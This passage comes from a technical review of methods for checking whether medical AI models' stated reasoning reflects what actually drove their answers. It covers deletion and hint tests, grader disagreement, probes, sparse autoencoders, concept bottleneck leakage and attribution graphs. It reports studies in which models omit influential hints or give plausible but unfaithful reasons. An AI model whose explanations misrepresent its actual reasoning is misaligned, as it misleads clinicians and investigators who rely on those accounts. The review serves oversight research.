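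Across all six models, deletion changed the answer for 23.3 percent of the cited concepts. The average score was 0.212 when the original answer was right and 0.398 when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and then add plausible clinical reasons. If so, the reasons given for errors would be more faithful than those given for correct diagnoses, which would help people investigate errors.

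But the same numbers would appear if the models were just less sure of their wrong answers. Suppose that any deletion moves the margin between the two leading answers by one point in a random direction. An answer that leads by half a point will change in half of the deletions and score 0.5, while an answer that leads by three points will never change and will score zero. Neither explanation is more faithful, because the content of the deleted text made no difference.

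The data fit this account well. Bolla and colleagues asked each model each question ten times, and more consistent answers tended to get lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.466). MedGemma scored 0.90 on the questions where its answers were least consistent. Overdetermination may also lower the scores of right answers, since removing any one finding doesn't change a well-supported diagnosis.

To separate these possibilities, researchers need to know how often the answer changes when they delete something the explanation did not cite. Neither Bolla and colleagues nor Afolabi and colleagues report this control. Bolla and colleagues did test how often paraphrasing the whole question changed the answer, which gives a rough idea of each model's instability.

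| Model | Answer changed after deleting a cited concept | Answer changed after a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as deleting evidence that the model had cited. For the other three, especially DeepSeek-R1, deletion had a larger effect, so some of the cited concepts probably affected their answers. The comparison is imperfect because a paraphrase changes more words than a deletion and can lose content. In the newborn's case, the one paraphrase that changed the answer seems to have replaced the mention of the jaw and palate with "distinct facial features".

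In *SAE-Audit*, a study of whether models can predict if a clinical trial will be completed, Shen (2026) used a better control. He deleted the passages that an explanation cited, then the same number of random passages, and took the ratio of the two effects. A ratio of 1 means the cited passages mattered no more than random ones.

### Edits to the question and to the chain

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions, which they edited in two ways. Some edits changed the clinical content, for example by turning "mild" into "severe", negating a finding or changing the patient's age. Others were neutral, such as adding an irrelevant fact, and should have made no difference. They also edited the chain of thought by cutting it short, deleting steps or swapping a decisive word, and let the model continue from the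 altered text.

In the open-weight models, edits meant to matter changed the answer at most about eight percentage points more often than neutral edits did, and for several models there was no difference. Corrupting the chain of thought or leaving it out typically left accuracy unchanged. These results suggest that the models could mostly answer the questions without the reasoning they wrote, which is less surprising for exam questions than it would be for a long, messy patient record.

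On the study's main measure, 72.9 percent of clinically meaningful edits to the question left the answer unchanged and were not reflected in the chain. But two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5 percent of them. Keeping the answer was therefore usually reasonable, and a short explanation can properly leave out a detail that doesn't affect the answer. The 72.9 percent is better read as an upper limit on how often the chains were at fault.

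Some of the chains were plainly wrong, though. In a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Xu and colleagues changed "acute" to "chronic". Llama-3.1-8B wrote that mountain sickness is "also known as acute mountain sickness", reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer as before. A reader could see the misreading by comparing that chain with the question, without running any experiment.

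### Measuring the size of each influence

Counting changed answers treats a finding that nearly changed the diagnosis like one that did nothing. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measured influence on a continuous scale instead. They asked each model the same question 50 times to estimate how often it gave each answer, used GPT-4o to rewrite the question without one concept, and asked another 50 times. When the edit is a single removal, the causal effect of a concept is

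CE = Σ P′(y) log [P′(y) / P(y)],

summed over the possible answers y, where P(y) is the probability of an answer to the original question and P′(y) is its probability after the edit. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the answers keep the same probabilities. With two possible answers and natural logarithms, a fall from 90 to 80 percent for the favoured answer gives an effect of about 0.04, and a fall from 90 to 60 percent gives about 0.31.

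The second number is the share of explanations that cite the concept as an influence. A model's faithfulness on a question is the correlation between the two numbers across all the concepts in the question. The score therefore falls both when explanations omit influential concepts and when they cite concepts that made no difference. It also avoids some of the distortion that indecision causes in Bolla and colleagues' score, because a deletion has a measured effect of zero if the model is split evenly between two answers both before and after it, even if the answer differs between two particular runs.

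On 30 MedQA questions about patients, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. These scores are so uncertain that the ranking means little (the 90 percent interval for Claude is 0.01 to 0.59). The individual cases are more informative. In one, a 19-year-old woman collapsed at cheerleading practice with low blood pressure and a slow pulse. She was alert when she reached the hospital, denied being underweight and refused fluids and meals. The question asked for the best long-term treatment.

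Claude's explanations never cited her mental status on arrival, which had the largest effect of any concept (0.32). They always cited her vital signs (0.07) and nearly always cited her refusal of treatment (0.10). If this answer had been an error, a doctor who read the explanation would have looked for the cause in the wrong place. The edit to her mental status would also need checking, because the same sentence describes her as alert and anorexic, and a rewrite that lost both facts would exaggerate the effect of her mental status.

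For GPT-4o, those three concepts had effects of only 0.02 to 0.04. Differences that small are weak evidence of which concept mattered most, so a correlation based on them is unreliable. Matton and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, because the model can infer a removed concept from one that remains, and they propose removing several at once.

### Can an explanation be faithful without mentioning the hint?

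Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint tests label explanations unfaithful when they are only incomplete. A network's computation is spread over many units, so any readable account of it has to leave things out. In their experiments, on general reasoning questions and mostly with small models, the standard hint test labelled at least 80 percent of the chains of thought unfaithful. In one further test, they replaced each of those chains with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 percent for one model, which shows that the chain had contributed to the answer in those cases.

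They also found that hints can influence a model's advice through a chain of thought that never mentions them. In the asthma patient's case, her brother's remark might lead the model to write about her normal temperature and ability to speak in full sentences rather than her breathing rate, and that text might then lead it to advise an appointment tomorrow. The chain would be part of the cause of the advice, so correcting it could change the advice even though it never mentions the brother.

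A third argument is that models may leave out the hint for lack of opportunity. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 chains for each question and calculated the probability that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. If c of the n chains that followed the hint also mention it, this probability is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With a professor's opinion as the hint, the figure for Gemma-3-4B came close to 90 percent at k = 16. The other two models stayed below 50 percent, and for hints hidden in metadata or in the formatting of the examples, more chains made little difference.

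This argument is weaker than the other two, because the probability must rise with k unless no chain mentions the hint. If 2 of 10 chains mention it, someone who reads one chain has a 20 percent chance of learning about it, and someone who reads five of them has a 78 percent chance, even though the chains themselves are no more complete. The result still gives investigators a reason to generate many explanations of the same error, since a rare one may mention an influence that the others omit. The result may also apply to Afolabi and colleagues' test, which allowed the models only a few sentences.

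Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but argue that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. They also distinguish omissions by how harmful they are. A chain of thought that leaves out a mental shortcut can still be useful if other evidence confirms it, but one that gives invented reasons for a hinted answer is misleading. For a clinical error, much of the dispute is about words. Whether we call the asthma explanation incomplete or unfaithful, it leaves out the one fact from which the clinic could learn that it should protect the system from relatives' remarks.

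### The grader changes the result

Even if researchers agree on what to look for, they have to decide whether a given chain of thought acknowledges a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three graders to the same 10,276 chains from 12 open-weight models, all from cases where a hint had changed the answer. The questions covered general knowledge and science rather than clinical cases. A program that searched for set phrases counted 74.4 percent of the chains as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to judge chains without a matching phrase raised the figure to 82.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, judging all the chains alone, counted 69.7 percent as faithful.

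The gap was widest for sycophancy hints, in which someone such as a professor suggests an answer. The phrase search with the panel accepted 97.3 percent of these chains, and Claude accepted 53.9 percent. The phrase search with the panel accepted 883 chains that Claude did not, while Claude accepted only 2 that the other grader did not. The choice of grader also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first under one grader and seventh under the other.

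Young attributes the disagreement to different standards, with one grader looking for a mention of the hint and the other asking whether the answer depended on it. *Lie to Me* (2026), which describes the same data, shows that the difference arises at the phrase search. The panel and Claude were both asked whether the hint was "load-bearing", but the panel never saw chains in which the search had already found a match. A chain that says "the professor suggested B, but let me work it out" and then argues for B on other grounds would therefore count as faithful without reaching the panel. Nobody labelled the chains by hand, so the study cannot show which grader was closer to the truth.

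This uncertainty concerns the hints that matter most for clinical use, because sycophancy hints most resemble a relative's reassurance or a patient's own theory. It affects Afolabi and colleagues' result for Claude more than their results for ChatGPT and Gemini. Their phrase search would miss an acknowledgement in unusual words, but it found none from ChatGPT or Gemini, and a stricter standard could not lower that count. Claude's 51 percent is less certain, because a grader that checked whether the answer depended on the hint might have accepted fewer of those explanations.

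### Using stated reasons to find the cause of an error

Experts can't settle whether a stated reason is faithful by reading it. Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The physicians gave ChatGPT 4.03 out of 5 for accuracy, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49. The lay people rated ChatGPT and Claude almost the same for trustworthiness, at 3.98 and 3.91. These ratings measure the quality of the text, not whether the stated reasons produced the answers. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) makes the same distinction for its own scoring system, and says that testing whether reasoning produced an answer requires changing the evidence or the reasoning and observing the result.

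Agreement between models on an answer doesn't verify the reasons they state for it. In Bolla and colleagues' study, pairs of models gave the same answer 81 percent of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 9 percent on average. Some of that gap may come from models using different names for the same finding.

Asking for reasons can also change the answer. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, compared 95 models on 87 tasks that used real clinical text. When told to work step by step, 82 of the models scored lower than when told to give only the answer. The stronger models lost less; GPT-4o, for example, dropped 3.5 points. If a hospital's system gave its advice without a chain of thought and an investigator later asks it to reason through the case, the explanation may describe a different computation from the one that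 produced the advice.

Stated reasons are still useful as leads. Some can be checked directly, since a chain that misstates a finding shows an error that anyone with the record can confirm. Others suggest an experiment. For the asthma patient, an investigator could run the original record 20 times, delete the evidence that the explanation cites, and then delete other candidates that it does not mention. Deleting a neutral sentence of similar length would provide the missing control. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

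| Text deleted from the record | Runs that advise waiting |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 of 20 |
| "She can speak in full sentences" (cited) | 17 of 20 |
| "She has no fever" (cited) | 18 of 20 |
| Both cited findings | 16 of 20 |
| The brother's remark (not cited) | 4 of 20 |
| A sentence about her job | 18 of 20 |

Here the cited findings made little difference, even together, and the remark that the explanation left out was necessary for most of the wrong advice. The investigator found this only by thinking to test something that the model had not mentioned. In a record with hundreds of entries, investigators may not think to test the true cause.

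Experiments on the text also can't show whether the model failed to detect a warning sign or detected it but gave more weight to other evidence. Distinguishing the two requires access to the model's activations.

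## Reading clinical concepts in a model's activations

Anyone who can download a model's weights can run it on a patient's description and record every activation. Working out what the activations represent is harder. Researchers usually start by looking for activation patterns that correlate with a clinical fact, such as fast breathing or a collapsed lung.

### Linear probes

A probe for ketoacidosis needs a set of patients whose diagnosis is already known. The researcher runs the model on each patient's description, records the activation at one layer, and trains a small classifier to tell patients with the disease from the others. A linear probe turns an activation a into a probability,

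p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a + b)),

where w holds one weight for each number in the activation, b is an offset, and w · a is the activation's reading along the direction w. Training adjusts w and b to make p high for patients with the disease and low for the rest. It leaves the model itself alone.

In the toy triage network, suppose training produces the weights (0.8, 0, 0.6) and an offset of −1. For the patient with thirst and vomiting, whose activation is (1.5, 0, 1.0), w · a + b = 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69. For the patient with a drooping face, the result is −0.7, which gives a probability of 0.33.

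A linear probe is a simple classifier, but it can still fit noise. With 4,096 numbers per patient, it can nearly always split 4,000 patients perfectly into two groups, even if the groups were assigned by coin toss. Its accuracy is therefore informative only when measured on patients outside its training set.

A probe may work on new patients without relying on anything the model learned. An untrained network with random weights scrambles its input but doesn't erase it, so a probe can often recover something. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists probes among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. To account for this, researchers can train the same probe on an untrained copy of the model and report the difference in performance. They can also compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the words of the description, because a probe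 that responds to "fruity breath" may be detecting the phrase rather than a diagnosis.

### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no labels, because it borrows the model's own output step. A language model turns its last activation into logits by rescaling it and multiplying it by a table U, which holds one list of weights for every token in the vocabulary. The lens applies that step to the activation a_ℓ of an earlier layer ℓ:

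logits at layer ℓ = U · norm(a_ℓ),

where norm is the rescaling. Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, point out that this amounts to removing all the layers after ℓ. For two one-token answers, the lens gives a margin at every layer,

m_ℓ = (u_correct − u_wrong) · norm(a_ℓ),

where u_correct and u_wrong are the two answers' lists of weights. Suppose the margin of "emergency" over "tomorrow" is 0.1 at layer 10, 1.5 at layer 20 and −1 at the end. That would suggest that the model leaned towards emergency care halfway through and that something in the later layers overturned it.

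The lens is a probe whose weights come from the output step instead of from training, so an ordinary probe can detect a concept that the lens misses. In the toy network, the output weights (0.2, 1.5, 0.1) are almost perpendicular to the probe's weights (0.8, 0, 0.6), so a strong sign of a metabolic crisis adds little to the urgency total.

If the lens doesn't show a diagnosis, that is weak evidence that the diagnosis is absent from the model's activations. Early layers may store information in a form that only later layers convert into words. A variant called the tuned lens addresses this by training a correction for each layer. The lens can also miss medical terms because it reads single tokens, and a word like "ketoacidosis" usually takes several.

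### Maps of medical knowledge

Marinescu and colleagues tried to find out which layers of five open language models handle patients' ages, symptoms, diseases, drugs and doses. They combined four methods. Two of them, removing a layer and swapping in its output from another prompt, intervene on the model. A third measures how sensitive the model's loss, the error that training minimises, is to the weights in each layer. The fourth is a reading method. It feeds the model short sentences such as "A patient has headache", records the activations, and compresses them with UMAP, a technique that keeps neighbouring points close together. A silhouette score then measures how well the points form the expected groups:

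s = (d_other − d_own) / max(d_own, d_other),

where d_own is a point's average distance to its own group and d_other its average distance to the nearest other group. A score of 1 means tight, separate groups, and a score near 0 means that they overlap.

The methods placed most medical knowledge in the first half of the layers in Llama-3.3-70B, but most of them placed it in the second half in Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. The locations were often vague. Llama's knowledge of diseases, for example, appeared in layers 0 to 5 or possibly 27 to 37. The models also grouped diseases only weakly, with silhouette scores at their best layers ranging from 0.21 for Qwen to −0.03 for MedGemma. Google trained MedGemma specifically for medicine, so its last place suggests that the score misses much of a model's medical knowledge.

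Age looked much clearer. A straight-line fit recovered it almost perfectly in all five models, with an R² of at least 0.98 at the best layer (1 is a perfect fit). But the prompts were sentences like "He is 20 years old", so the result mainly shows that the models retained a number they had just read. At one layer, Llama's activations also jumped between the ages of 17 and 18. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that Llama may treat young patients as a separate group and show biases towards them. This would matter if Llama missed diagnoses in teenagers, but they did not test for that. Some of their prompts described a patient, such as a 75-year-old with memory problems whose most likely diagnosis was dementia, but they used these prompts to locate knowledge in the layers, not to study wrong answers.

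### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only what a researcher thinks to look for. A sparse autoencoder works without a list of concepts, which makes it attractive for errors with an unknown cause. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, use the standard version, which has two steps. An encoder turns the activation a into a longer list of feature values f, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

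f = ReLU(W_e(a − b_d) + b_e)

â = W_d f + b_d

W_e and W_d are tables of learned weights, b_e and b_d are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction in activation space. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstructed activation. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature and is scaled by λ.

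For example, two features that each copy one unit could rebuild the toy activation (1.5, 0, 1.0) exactly, with values of 1.5 and 1.0. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25. A single feature in the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6) with a value of 1.8 rebuilds the activation as (1.44, 0, 1.08). The squared error is 0.01 and the loss is 0.01 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.19, so training leads to the single feature. But the rebuilt activation is slightly wrong, and in a real model the discarded part might matter to a diagnosis. Newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features.

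The features come without names, so somebody has to look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common. Metzger and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin". One physician might label it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". Heart muscle has died only in the first condition, so an explanation of a missed heart attack could depend on who wrote the labels. Metzger and colleagues recommend keeping the labels of several physicians and reporting how often they agree. They also treat the features as a source of hypotheses about failures, not as sufficient evidence that a recommendation is safe.

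### Features in a radiology report generator

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, applied the method to MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that writes the findings section of a chest X-ray report. They recorded 34.7 million activations at a middle layer, each with 4,096 numbers, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features.

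Labelling so many by hand was impractical, so they gave the job to GPT-4o. For each feature, GPT-4o read 50 examples, some that activated the feature strongly and some that did not, and wrote a description. It then used that description to predict which of up to 200 new examples would activate the feature. The score was F₁, which combines precision (the share of predicted activations that were real) with recall (the share of real activations that GPT-4o predicted):

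F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Some descriptions scored very well, such as those for the placement or removal of chest tubes (0.96) and for a twisted or calcified aorta (0.89). But only 288 features (1.8 percent) scored above 0.75, and 46 percent scored below 0.5, which Bouzid and colleagues treat as the level of random guessing. That baseline is too low, because if GPT-4o had answered "yes" to every example in a balanced set, its precision would be 0.5 and its recall 1, for an F₁ of 0.67. Recall was in fact consistently higher than precision, because many descriptions were too general.

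It is also unclear how much these features reveal about images. GPT-4o was given only text, because Bouzid and colleagues did not trust it to read X-rays. The recorded activations also came mostly from text, because the researchers kept only the last of the 1,369 tokens that MAIRA-2 uses to represent each image. Each case therefore contributed at most three image tokens out of about 220. The text included the radiologist's own findings, so a feature labeled "pleural effusion" might respond to fluid in the image, to those words in the report, or to both.

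That ambiguity matters for explaining errors. When MAIRA-2 leaves an effusion out of its report, a feature that responds only to words about effusions would not activate, whether or not the model had detected the fluid. Bouzid and colleagues studied which concepts MAIRA-2 represents and whether researchers can use them to alter its reports, but did not investigate why it misses findings.

### Features in scans and pathology slides

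The wording of reports cannot confuse the analysis of image models that involve no text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) analysed 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans using two image foundation models, which are large networks whose activations serve as a starting point for many tasks. BiomedParse specialises in biomedical images, while DINOv3 is a general-purpose model. With just ten features, BiomedParse kept 87.8 percent of its performance on tasks such as recognising anatomy, and DINOv3 kept 82.4 percent.

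These are percentages of the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing. BiomedParse's full activations reached 0.907, so guessing alone would reach 55 percent of that. Its ten features reached about 0.80. Measured from the level of guessing, they kept (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.907 − 0.50), or roughly 73 percent, and DINOv3's ten kept about 61 percent. These results are still impressive for ten numbers out of more than a thousand.

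Wesp and colleagues also tested an untrained copy of BiomedParse, a control that many probe studies lack. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed its activations quite accurately, but their features reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.65. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the features are meaningful. The result also suggests that some, but not most, of the apparent knowledge of anatomy comes from the images and the network's architecture alone.

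To name the features, one copy of MedGemma described the 100 most coherent ones in each model, and a second copy tried to pick the correct description from five options. The second copy was right for 70 of BiomedParse's features and 83 of DINOv3's. No clinician checked the descriptions, which covered things like the type of scan, the body part and the viewing plane. The dataset contained only normal anatomy, so the study shows that features can capture what a healthy abdomen looks like but doesn't test whether they can explain a missed diagnosis.

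*EXPOSE* comes closer to identifying a cause of error. Pathology models can perform worse on slides from a different scanner, perhaps because their activations mix information about the tissue with information about the equipment. Witte and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 3,840 features on images of prostate cancer tissue. Using pairs of images of the same tissue from two scanners, they trained a linear probe on the features to tell the scanners apart. They labeled the features with the largest weights for the second scanner "scanner features", set them to zero, and trained a second classifier on the remaining features to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. The results below are AUROCs.

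| Input to the relapse classifier | The two known scanners | Four unfamiliar ways of preparing or digitising slides |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All 3,840 features | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| 256 scanner features removed | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| 3,500 scanner features removed | 0.692 | 0.622 |

The probe shows that the activations carry information about the scanner. The evidence that this information causes errors is much weaker, since removing it improved performance by about one percentage point at most. On the unfamiliar slides, performance improved only after 91 percent of the features were removed, and the remaining classifier, with 340 inputs, might generalise better simply because it is smaller. All the slides came from one in-house collection, so the experiment does not cover differences between medical centres. It also compares only average scores and does not trace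 any individual missed relapse to a scanner feature.

### Are single neurons readable already?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

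In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped produce some of the early examples. An audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90 percent had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. The history of an apparent mixture often explained it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

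In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the expert blocks of another Qwen model, the parts that the model uses selectively, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though. A description of a "collapsed lung" neuron would have to distinguish collapsed lungs from pneumonia before a radiologist could rely on it.

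*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automatic description of what activates this neuron does not include the name, so a label based on inputs alone can miss what a neuron adds to the output.

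An explanation made of readable neurons can still be unreadable if it involves too many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss is allowed to rise by 2.9 percent. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These results don't contradict the 90 percent estimate, which inneratom-ai has yet to test. But a full account of one token could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, although explaining why a model gave one answer rather than another may require far fewer.

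Neurons are appealing for investigating clinical errors because an investigator could search them without first training a dictionary. Where labelled cases exist, a trained probe is probably the better detector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. All these results come from general-purpose models, and nobody has yet shown that neurons can explain a missed diagnosis.

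### Models that must decide through named concepts

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes and build models that are interpretable from the start. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it, that any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and that users cannot tell which. Rudin also denied that interpretable models are generally less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful variables such as age and blood pressure.

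Her first argument is strongest against explanations of a model's behaviour as a whole. It is weaker against an explanation of one error, which only needs to be right about that error and close alternatives to it. Her second argument applies less easily to X-rays, where the inputs are pixels.

Concept bottleneck models try to bring her approach to such inputs. One part of the model, g, turns the input x into scores for named concepts, and another part, h, makes the decision from those scores alone:

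ĉ = g(x), ŷ = h(ĉ).

Suppose a triage model scores three concepts from 0 to 1, computes urgency as 3 × deep, fast breathing + 0.5 × vomiting + 0.5 × thirst, and advises emergency care if the total is above 2. For the ketoacidosis patient, it scores the breathing at 0.2 and the other two at 0.9. The total is 1.5, so it advises waiting. The low breathing score explains the error, and a person can check it without a probe. A doctor who sees that the patient is breathing deeply and fast can change the score to 1, which raises the total to 3.9 and corrects the advice.

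The explanation fails if information leaks around the concepts. A score can be any number between 0 and 1, so the model could learn to give vomiting patients 0.90 if they arrived by day and 0.94 if they arrived by night. The doctor would read "vomiting" in both cases, while h could use the difference. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures this leakage for concept i as

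max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where y is the correct decision, cᵢ is the true concept and ĉᵢ is the model's score for it. H(y) is the uncertainty about y, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If y is an even split, H(y) is 1 bit. If truly knowing whether a patient is vomiting provides 0.2 bits about urgency but the model's vomiting score provides 0.5, the leakage is 0.3.

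*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers gave each training image the concept labels of another, randomly chosen image and retrained the model. The concepts then carried no information about the image, so a model that based its decisions solely on them could only guess. The study's proposed model passed, but an existing type called LF-CBM leaked strongly. The test used everyday photographs, not medical images.

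According to *Certified, Not Explained* (2026), leakage inflates accuracy and makes corrections to the concepts less reliable. In the triage example, changing the breathing score might then fail to correct the advice, or correct it for the wrong reason. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows that scores can misrepresent their concepts even without leakage.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 before the decision. Rounding leaves no room for hidden differences in the scores, but it also discards uncertainty about, for example, a faint shadow on an X-ray. Other designs let extra information bypass the concepts, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that closing such a bypass can substantially reduce performance. However, a model with a bypass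 can score every concept correctly and still give the wrong diagnosis, for a reason that none of the concepts covers.

*CXR-LanIC* (Tang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), a recent chest X-ray system, shows how hard it is to avoid leaks in practice. It takes its concepts from a trained classifier's activations instead of a doctor's list. The team trained 100 transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict one set of activations from another. From the resulting 1.5 million units, they selected about 5,000 patterns. The system predicts each of five findings, such as an enlarged heart, from a weighted sum of 20 to 50 of these patterns.

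Those patterns do not have names yet, but Tang and colleagues plan to have Claude describe them and radiologists check the explanations for 100 cases. The 88 percent accuracy they report is for the original classifier, not the interpretable version. The design also leaks label information into the input, because each transcoder takes in the radiologist's report along with the X-ray, and the diagnostic labels come from the same report. A pattern could therefore carry the answer from the report to the prediction without using the image, and a new X-ray would not yet have a report.

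### Comparing missed cases with caught ones

All these tools except concept bottlenecks could help explain errors by comparing cases the model gets right with cases it gets wrong. Suppose a model assesses 200 patients with ketoacidosis and wrongly recommends that 100 of them wait. An investigator could compare a probe's readings in the two groups. Clearly lower readings among the missed patients would suggest that the model extracted less information about the disease from their descriptions, while similar readings would point to a fault later in the model's processing. Kale and Bajwa's work on pneumothorax went some way toward such a comparison, but the feature studies of MAIRA-2, CT and MRI scans, and prostate tissue did not include one.

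The comparison can mislead when investigators search thousands of features for one that differs between the groups. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software found brain activity that seemed to reflect the people's emotions, because it had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. MAIRA-2's dictionary has 16,384 features. Even if none were related to the misses, investigators would expect about 16 to differ by chance at the one-in-a-thousand level. They would have to correct for this and confirm any promising feature on new patients.

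Even a confirmed difference may not cause the misses. Vague descriptions could both lower a probe's readings and worsen the advice, even if the advice doesn't depend on what the probe measures.

### Decoded but not used

The toy network shows this limit exactly. The patient with thirst and vomiting has a crisis reading of 1.8 and an urgency total of 0.4. An activation of (0, 0.25, 0.25) would have a crisis reading of only 0.15 but the same urgency total. A probe could easily tell the two activations apart, but the network would give the same advice for both.

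Large networks can hold far more information of this kind. A language model processing a patient's record retains names, dates and phrasing because they may help predict a later word, and a probe may recover all of them. The models Marinescu and colleagues studied retained a patient's age almost perfectly, but that alone does not show whether a 70-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same chest pain would get different advice. To find out, someone would have to change the age in the text or the activations and see whether the advice changed.

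## Changing internal features to test what caused an answer

A researcher can change a patient's age by editing the record, but a diagnosis that the model may have inferred is harder to change because it exists only in the activations. The three main ways to intervene on activations are setting a feature to zero (ablation), raising or lowering it while the model runs (steering), and overwriting part of an activation with values from another input (patching). If the answer changes, the feature can influence it, but it is harder to show that the feature produced the model's original answer.

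### How researchers build an attribution graph

Researchers have millions of features to choose from, so they need a way to decide which ones to change. They can find candidates using an attribution graph, which estimates which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these graphs for its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

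Besides the attention heads that move information between tokens, each layer of such a model contains an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes the information at each token. The researchers work in five steps:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that reproduces the outputs of all the MLPs from a small number of active features. The one for Haiku has 30 million features.
2. They run the prompt and record which features are active.
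3. They build a substitute for the model on that prompt. It uses the features in place of the MLPs, copies the attention patterns from the original run, and adds error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
4. They calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to every later one and to the output.
5. They remove the weakest contributors, which typically cuts the number of features tenfold, and group related features by hand.

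The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A = a × w,

where a is the activation of s and w is the weight of the connection between them in the substitute. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the contributions to t add up to its total input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pregnancy feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, a blood pressure feature 3 and 0.4, and a headache feature 2 and 0.1. They contribute 2.0, 1.2 and 0.2 to a diagnosis feature, so pregnancy provides 59 percent of its input.

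The error terms guarantee that the substitute gives the same output as the real model on this prompt, so matching outputs are not evidence that the two work the same way. Without error terms, the largest substitute for a smaller test model chose the same next token as that model only half the time. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a set of hypotheses, which they test by changing features in the real model.

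### The preeclampsia case

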